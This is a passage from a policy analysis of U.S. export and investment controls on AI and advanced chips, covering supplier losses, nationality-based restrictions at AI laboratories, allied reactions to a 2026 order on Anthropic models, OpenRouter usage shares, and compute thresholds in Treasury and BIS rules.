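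Over the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares fell 2.5 per cent further than standard market models predicted. That is an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies.

The suppliers did not make up for this elsewhere, gaining no significant number of new customers at home or in allied countries within three years. The listed Chinese companies adapted faster. They signed up new Chinese suppliers, and the non-U.S. companies that already sold to them earned more.

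The $130 billion is an estimate of what investors expected, not money anyone paid. The revenue and jobs estimates may be somewhat high because the researchers left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

The study also measures end-user listings. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo cites it as evidence that the October 2022 chip controls will cripple American toolmakers. But the study's company accounts stop in 2022, so they can show very little about a rule that took effect that October, and nothing about its restrictions on U.S. persons.

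For a complete break with China, Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the think tank ITIF, estimates that U.S. chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. This is a model of a hypothetical case that goes well beyond any rule BIS has written. Its breakdown of who would gain is more useful:

- South Korean companies: $21 billion
- EU companies: $15 billion
- Taiwanese companies: $14 billion
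- Japanese companies: $12 billion
- mainland Chinese companies: $9 billion

Companies in the first four places would pick up about 80 per cent of the lost sales. Much of the cost of an item control therefore depends on whether friendly governments adopt it too.

The evidence is divided on exporters' common warning that lost revenue means less research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites one think-tank study containing this warning and another that found no harm to innovation at 30 companies. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers cut staff but not capital spending, which fits the second study's finding, although capital spending is only a rough guide to research.

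### American staff as a legal risk

After BIS restricted Americans' help to advanced Chinese chip plants in October 2022, U.S. companies pulled their people out of those plants. Triolo says the companies then lost much of their insight into how Chinese chipmaking was developing, a loss that would not appear in sales figures. Triolo advises companies on China and opposes much of the policy, but this claim is believable because engineers who repair a plant's machines learn a lot about the plant.

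The cost of the withdrawal is hard to estimate because BIS tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in the same rule that restricted U.S. persons. The two kinds of control also interact, since a machine is worth much less to a plant that can't get it serviced. A toolmaker that lost a Chinese contract that winter may have lost it because of the equipment controls, the restrictions on its engineers, or both.

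An American who worked directly for such a plant could lose her job, while a Korean colleague could keep working there under U.S. law.

An AI consultancy in Dubai has a reason to hire a Canadian over an equally good American. If it hires the American, it has to check whether each of her projects might help a listed programme or user, and keep her off some of them. BIS's exclusion for staff of allied companies would not help her, because it applies only to the chip rule.

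Service companies also face more paperwork, because they have to examine clients rather than products. Suppose a developer needs 40 hours to work out whether its model is on the control list. It does this once, however many customers it has. A consultancy that spends two hours checking each of 1,000 clients needs 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, and has to check a client again when its business changes.

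### What a nationality rule does to a laboratory

The June 2026 order to Anthropic barred the company's own foreign employees from the two models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading U.S. laboratories were born abroad. They conclude that such a ban prevents most engineers at these laboratories from using their employers' best models.

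The figure does not fully support that conclusion, because many people born abroad have become U.S. citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not cover them. If half of the 70 per cent had done so, a ban would still remove 35 per cent of the technical staff, which would be a severe loss.

Universities are more exposed. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) cites a 2021 count in which foreign nationals made up 74 per cent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72 per cent in computer and information sciences. The count measures nationality, which the deemed-export rule depends on. The article argues that if BIS controlled a wide range of advanced AI, universities would have to cut back their research or run separate projects for students with the right citizenship. The exclusion for fundamental research would protect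 much of this work, but not projects that need a company's unpublished weights.

American laboratories may also find it harder to replace the people they lose. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone. The order did not cause this drop, which came before it.

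A rule based on who is acting avoids most of these problems. Under section 744.6, a Canadian engineer in California has the same duties as her American colleagues, so she can train the same models, read the same code and fix the same safeguards.

Nationality also matters when laboratories test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that many of the best testers are Canadian, British or European. Sharing unpublished results with them can be a deemed export, and permission can take a month or more, while companies want to finish their tests within weeks. The EAR allow certain biological technology to go to 43 mostly allied countries without a licence, but the State Department's rules on militarised agents have no such exemption. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the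 White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation.

### How customers and governments reacted in June 2026

Foreign users of Fable 5 lost access without warning, and most had no remedy in their contracts. Politicians in several allied countries saw this as a lesson about depending on the United States. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been cut off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI infrastructure was as essential as electricity and warned that whoever controls it can unplug it.

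The order came days before a G7 summit in France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and he evidently wanted Europe to depend less on American models in the long run. But he also asked for wider access to Mythos so that Europe could use it for cyber-defence, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

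It is harder to find decisions that the order caused. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter, proposed ways to increase European autonomy. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package on 3 June, before Anthropic released Fable 5. The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but by mid-June the Commission had not said exactly where the money would come from.

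Competitors moved faster, and within days the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which it advertised as something no government could withdraw. Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent in a day (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*), though investors were reacting to the new product as well as to the order. Japan's Sakana AI promoted a system as free of export-control risk, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

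All three releases were surely marketed in response to Commerce's order, but the work was probably already done, since developers rarely build a competitive model in a few days. Graylin and Rosenwasser, however, treat the releases themselves as responses to the order. Japan also suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for cyber-defence, which would have replaced one American supplier with another.

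The lasting harm would be lost trust. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Even allies, then, will pay a lot for independence from a supplier that has never cut them off. Few governments could build their own alternatives to the most advanced AI models, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. But a government can download an open-weight model immediately, which was never possible with a satellite system.

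### Chinese models before and after the order

The most common evidence that customers left comes from OpenRouter, a platform developers use to send requests to models from many companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

Most of that rise came before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed the most tokens for 30 weeks in a row, up to the week ending on 22 November. That run began in the week of 27 April, more than six weeks before Lutnick's letter. According to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, U.S. companies were already sending more tokens to Chinese models than to American ones in March, and the Chinese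 share of their traffic tripled between mid-January and July, to about 58 per cent.

An unsigned web article, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), gives weekly shares of OpenRouter's traffic around the 18 days of the order. The table groups these figures.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
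| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The table seems to contradict the article's conclusion that Z.ai took the 3.1 points Anthropic lost after its peak. The five Chinese companies' combined share fell slightly during June, so Z.ai gained no more than the other four lost. Anthropic's share also peaked in the week it launched Fable 5, and its drop from the week before the launch was 1.5 points.

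The figures are also rough. The article puts Z.ai's early share at zero, but its own daily data show an older Z.ai model processing about 63 billion tokens a day, which would be nearly 2 per cent of the total. Anthropic may have lost some customers that month because of the order, but the data do not show a general move from American to Chinese models.

Price explains the longer trend better. OpenRouter's analysts say Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones, according to Fortune (2026). The saving on a finished task can be smaller, because some cheap models use more tokens. GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens for a task that takes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 16,000.

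The way people use models has made price more important. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that software agents, which reread their own work many times during a task, sent 79 per cent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of tokens going to open-weight models from all countries rose from 31 to 73 per cent. The company attributes this rise to the models becoming good enough for agents.

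Token shares also overstate what American companies have lost. Customers on OpenRouter still spend nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. If those models process about 27 per cent of the tokens, customers pay roughly eight times as much per token for them as for open-weight models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes part of this to the cost of switching, and notes that use of both open and closed models grew after DeepSeek's 2025 release.

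OpenRouter is also an unusual market because its customers can easily change models. A bank that has built one company's model into its software would be slower to switch away or back. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the damage will be difficult to undo because Washington has to persuade customers that it is a reliable supplier. That may turn out to be right, but the evidence would come from contracts that companies and governments sign over several years rather than from a month of token counts.

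### Too much control or too little

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, uses the Anthropic case to restate an old problem. Controlling too little gives adversaries technology with military uses, while controlling too much deprives American companies of the revenue that pays for their next products and leads foreign buyers to look for other suppliers or develop their own. He says this has happened before with technologies including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites, encryption and semiconductors.

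Reinsch thinks both camps in Washington are wrong. Hawks assume that American technology will always be the best, so keeping it at home costs little. Their opponents want to sell it everywhere and ignore how much of it will end up in China and Russia. He sees no clearly right level of control and would rather the United States focus on innovating faster. That is sensible national policy, but it does not help an official decide whether to send a letter.

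The dilemma is less severe for a control that applies only to certain users. Section 744.6 lets an American who tunes a model for a Chinese shoe retailer keep her client, and a hospital in Manchester can keep its American software. Buyers unconnected to weapons or military intelligence have little reason to look for another supplier. This is the best economic argument for Weinstein and Wolf's proposal. But such a control is more likely to cover too little, because a rule that depends on knowing the client misses clients who hide what they do.

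There is good evidence that companies cut back further than the law requires, contrary to what the argument assumes. Crosignani and colleagues found that after BIS listed one of a U.S. supplier's customers, the supplier ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese companies than similar firms did, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. This happened even though the controls were lists of names, which are about as clear as a control on users can be.

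Even a little extra caution can cost a company more business than the rule itself. Suppose a company has 1,000 Chinese clients, and two of them work for military intelligence. The rule is meant to cost it those two contracts. If the company also drops 5 per cent of its other clients to be safe, it loses about 50 more contracts, 25 times as many as it loses to the rule.

The New York study may overstate the problem for services. The researchers think suppliers feared liability if unlisted customers resold goods to listed ones. A client can't resell a consultant's time, although it can pass on a model the consultant has tuned. But section 744.6 mostly describes military-intelligence users instead of naming them, so an American has more trouble identifying them than an exporter who can check a list. A narrow rule on U.S. persons probably costs much less than a worldwide ban on a product, but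 a good deal more than the value of the contracts it forbids.

Joint research is especially easy to discourage, because a university earns little from any one foreign project and has a lot to lose from an investigation. The controls can also discourage work that the government wants. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an American safety researcher who gets a model to set out steps for turning a pathogen into a weapon, so that her company can block such answers. On a literal reading of section 744.6, she might be helping to design a weapon. They think her work should be lawful, as it surely should, but BIS has not said so. They want BIS to confirm in writing that genuine safety tests need no licence. Without that assurance, a cautious lawyer could tell her to leave the pathogen question out of her tests.

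## Rules that combine a person, a use and a threshold

A rule that bars work for specified clients doesn't affect most buyers, but it requires Americans to check anyone who might be one of those clients. A numerical threshold can exempt the smallest jobs from these checks. Most U.S. controls on helping foreigners with dangerous technology apply to a class of people and specify a use or a user, and some also set a threshold. Two of these controls predate modern AI by decades.

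### Help with a listed weapon

Under ITAR, Americans need the State Department's approval before they provide a "defense service". This mainly means helping a foreign person with a defense article, at any stage from design to destruction. A defense article is anything described on the U.S. Munitions List. Military training of foreign forces also counts, even if it involves no particular weapon.

The rules bind citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals and companies incorporated in the United States. Unlike section 744.6, they do not treat an engineer as a U.S. person merely because she works in California on a visa.

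ITAR requires State Department approval even if everything the American uses is in the public domain. An American who adapts a free model to guide a Chinese missile therefore needs approval, and the department's policy is to refuse it for China. BIS left the public-domain question unsettled in its 2024 draft, because an exclusion for published software might have covered work on open-weight models.

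Any numerical thresholds in this system apply to the weapon. For example, the Munitions List covers guns above .50 calibre. An adviser therefore has to identify the weapon but does not have to measure the AI model. The drawback is that most military uses of AI involve no listed weapon. In July 2024, the State Department proposed a rule that would have covered some assistance to foreign armed forces and intelligence services, whether or not it involved a listed weapon.

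### Help with a foreign nuclear programme

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids people under U.S. jurisdiction to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) abroad without the Energy Secretary's authorisation. The Energy Department's Part 810 regulations list the activities covered, including enriching uranium, making fuel and developing reactors.

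Part 810 also applies when a U.S. company works through a foreign subsidiary it controls. Section 744.6 does not bind such subsidiaries directly. BIS could add a similar provision if it wanted to stop American AI companies from moving forbidden work abroad.

Scrutiny depends on the country and the activity. The department authorises most civilian reactor work in advance for a list of partner countries and asks companies to report it. Enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for bombs, need specific permission even for a close ally.

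Until 2015, the regulations also singled out research and test reactors able to run continuously above five megawatts of heat. Small teaching reactors produce very little plutonium, so a power threshold could separate them from the reactors that worried officials. That threshold was durable because physics limits how much plutonium a reactor of a given power can produce, whereas AI developers regularly get more out of the same computing power.

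Part 810 excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, so an American can publish a paper on reactor physics without permission. A similar exclusion for AI would leave much more uncontrolled, because many of the useful methods and models are already public.

### Investment in Chinese AI

The Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It restricts U.S. investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology, and its definition of a U.S. person is close to the one in section 744.6. An American company must also take reasonable steps to stop any foreign company it controls from making an investment that the rule would bar the American company from making.

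The Treasury forbids some investments in AI and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completion. Which rule applies depends on the system's intended use and on how many operations its developer used to train it.

| AI system the Chinese company develops | Investor must report | Investment forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system | Above 10^23 operations | Above 10^25 |
| System trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | Above 10^23 | Above 10^24 |
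| System intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Any amount | Above 10^25 |
| System designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, among other uses | Any amount | Above 10^25 |
| System designed only for such use, or that the company intends for it | Not applicable | Any amount |

An American fund may therefore invest in a company that trained a translation model with 5 × 10^22 operations, and need not report the deal. If the company used 5 × 10^23, the fund must report it. The fund is barred from investing if the company intends its model to pick targets for the Chinese army, even if training took only 10^20 operations.

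The second-to-last row is the hardest to apply. If a camera system is designed for both shopping centres and mass surveillance, an investor need only report the deal, unless the company intends to supply the system for surveillance. Two investors could look at the same product and disagree about what the company intends.

Checking whether a model meets the threshold is easier here than it would have been under ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, because an investor negotiating to buy part of a company can ask for its training records and refuse to sign without them.

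The Treasury's rules also cover AI for mass surveillance, which BIS's do not. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops such AI, but section 744.6 does not require her to get a licence before tuning a surveillance model for a Chinese city's police. Both agencies restrict what U.S. persons do, so this gap reflects different decisions about policing rather than a limit of controls on U.S. persons.

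Congress wrote controls on outbound investment into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence authorisation act signed on 18 December 2025. The law added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and extended the controls to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The Treasury has 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to issue regulations under it. The existing rule stays in force until the Treasury replaces it, and officials could use the rewrite to revise compute thresholds that date from 2024.

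### Renting chips abroad

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access to chips is an attempt to control a service through the hardware. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, and BIS had long treated such rentals as outside the EAR. According to Wiley's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule "materially narrows" that position without entirely reversing it.

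The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, but not for the rental itself. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

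The rule binds whoever handles the chips, whatever their nationality, so it can apply to a Norwegian data-centre company.

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also has no *de minimis* exemption, which usually excludes foreign products with only a small share of controlled U.S. content from the EAR. The rule therefore still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside BIS.

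### The 12 million line

BIS sets "significant" at more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, an engineer multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Most AI chips run about twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits. Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length cancels this out, so a manufacturer can't make the chip look faster or slower by quoting its speed at another precision. If the results still differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

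Nvidia's B200, for instance, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so each chip counts as 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 units. A customer with 333 of these chips has 11,988,000 units and is below the threshold. One more chip brings the total to 12,024,000, which is above it.

| Nvidia chip | Peak speed used | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | about 15,800 | about 760 |
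| B200 | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | up to 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |

The H100 figure agrees with an older conversion. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated a quota of 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 units per chip.

The threshold is well above what a small business needs. At $2 an hour each, renting 760 H100s would cost about $13 million a year. A data centre has few customers that large, so it can question each of them.

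The line is low compared with the largest training runs. At 16-bit precision, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Assume a developer achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice, or 3 × 10^17. It would then take:

- about four days to train a model with 10^23 operations;
- about 13 months for 10^25;
- more than ten years for 10^26.

Training in 8-bit precision would roughly halve these times. A Chinese company could thus stay just below BIS's threshold and, in about a year, train a model large enough that the Treasury would forbid Americans to invest in the company. The two thresholds serve different policies and need not match exactly, but the comparison shows that BIS's threshold slows advanced training without preventing it.

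BIS wrote that it wanted to keep data centres from supplying enough computing power to train or run advanced models. Its threshold limits frontier training more than it limits running finished models, because a finished model running on 333 B200 chips can answer a great many questions.

### Adding up data centres and customers

A Chinese company might rent 300 chips at each of ten sites to stay under the threshold. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This is sensible for training, because a developer that splits one run across several sites has to connect them. It is less effective against a company that trains separate small models at unconnected sites, or that serves different groups of users from each.

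It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to customers' combined computing power. Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied to "companies" from the covered countries, whereas Wiley's note refers to "an entity". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 B200 chips in one data centre. Each has 3.6 million units, and together they have 36 million. The data centre needs a licence to serve them if the threshold applies to the total, but not if it applies to each customer. Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS aggregates computing power. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

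### Shopping recommendations and chatbots

The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems can matter a great deal, as in the case of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a filing that showed how the company had gained access to the chips in Norway through Nscale, a British data-centre operator. The formal customer was ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, which accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's 2025 revenue.

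Two thousand B200 chips have a TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold. If ByteDance used them all to recommend videos, the exemption should apply. If it used them to train a chatbot, Nscale would need a licence to continue. The chips and the customer are the same in both cases, so Nscale has to find out what ByteDance runs on them, which can change from one day to the next.

Recommenders also use many of the same techniques as other AI systems. A customer could describe a large language model as part of a shopping service, and a data centre that cannot inspect the customer's code would have trouble disproving the claim.

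### When the use changes later

An export licence normally depends on what the exporter knows when the goods leave. But chips remain useful for years, and a data centre can replace its customers in a day, so BIS put a continuing duty on whoever controls the chips.

The EAR already define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use, so a chip can be "transferred" without moving. Suppose a Norwegian company bought 1,000 B200 chips in 2025 for European customers. In January 2027 it rents 300 of them to a Chinese AI developer, which comes to 10.8 million units and needs no licence. In March the developer asks for 40 more. These would bring the total to 12.24 million, above the threshold, so the company must get a licence first, even though it has never exported anything.

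Data centres that served such customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier deployments. Operators who thought they were following BIS's published position on cloud computing will probably dispute that they were breaking the law.

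The same rule contains a simpler control with no 12 million threshold. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that suppliers including Dell and Supermicro had been told to suspend shipments to the four Asian countries. If the report is right, the country control is the more likely cause, because it applies whether or not the buyer serves Chinese customers.

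### Bills to widen BIS's powers

BIS attached its new rule to chips because the EAR cover exports, reexports and transfers abroad. The rule applies to overseas data centres, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Those chips never leave the United States, but the company receives the same computing power as one that rents chips in Norway.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, wherever the item is. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. In January 2026 the House passed the bill again, by an overwhelming majority according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, and sent it to the Senate. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which users and how much computing to cover.

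The ENFORCE Act was closer to Weinstein and Wolf's idea. Representative Michael McCaul introduced the bill in May 2024. It would have let Commerce control exports of dangerous AI systems and, separately, require Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners develop them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired in January 2025.

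Its interim definition relied on abilities, such as automating cyberattacks or making weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, and gave no compute figure. An American consultant would therefore have had to judge whether her client's unfinished model might gain such an ability.

### What the number does in each design

| Rule or bill | Who is bound | Use or user that triggers it | Number |
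|---|---|---|---|
| Defence services (ITAR) | Americans and U.S. companies | Help with a listed weapon, or training foreign forces | Only in the descriptions of some weapons |
| Nuclear assistance (Part 810) | People under U.S. jurisdiction and foreign companies they control | Listed nuclear activities, sorted by country | Five megawatts for research reactors, until 2015 |
| Section 744.6, weapons and military intelligence | U.S. persons | Listed programmes and military-intelligence bodies | None |
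| Section 744.6, chip plants | U.S. persons | Chipmaking in Macau and D:5 countries | Measurements of the chips a plant makes |
| Outbound investment | U.S. persons, with duties over foreign companies they control | Chinese AI developers | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations, or none for the most worrying uses |
| Remote access to chips | Anyone who exports or transfers the chips | Foreign data centres serving companies from Macau and D:5 countries | 12 million TPP |
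| Remote Access Security Act | Those BIS chose to regulate | Foreign use of controlled items over a network | None in the bill |
| ENFORCE Act (expired) | Exporters and U.S. persons | AI systems with dangerous abilities | None in the interim definition |

The November rule identifies the harm by who the user is, and uses a number of chips to exempt customers too small to matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is worried about Chinese companies with a lot of computing power, but it does not claim that the 334th chip makes a company dangerous. The threshold determines when a data centre has to ask for permission. BIS similarly described an approach meant not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade" in its October 2023 revision of the chip controls.

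The Treasury uses its lowest threshold in much the same way, to spare investors from reporting deals with developers of small models. Above its 10^25 threshold, the Treasury forbids the investment even if the company makes only tutoring software, so the threshold itself has to serve as the measure of danger, as it did in ECCN 4E091. The measurements in the 2022 chip rule serve the same purpose, because BIS had no other way to separate forbidden plants from permitted ones.

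A threshold that only exempts small cases can be imprecise without doing much harm. If BIS sets it too low, some harmless customers have to apply for a licence, which BIS can grant case by case. If a threshold is used to measure danger, an error means that officials ban harmless work or permit the work they wanted to stop.

The 12 million exemption line will go out of date in two ways. First, as chips get faster, fewer are needed to pass it. It takes about 760 H100s but only 201 B300s, which fill fewer than three of Nvidia's large server racks, so more ordinary businesses will cross the line as they replace old equipment. Second, better training methods will let a customer below the line build a more capable model. At the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han's figures imply, a year of training just under the line would achieve nearly seven times as much three years from now as it does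 today. Raising the line would help the ordinary businesses but make the second problem worse.

An exemption for small customers is also dangerous if the worst users need little computing power. The Treasury therefore dropped its compute thresholds for systems intended for military, intelligence or surveillance work. BIS kept the same threshold for every customer in the November rule, so a Chinese military-intelligence unit that rents 50 B200 chips, or 1.8 million units, is far below it. An American cloud company that knew who the customer was would still need a licence under section 744.6, which has no minimum.
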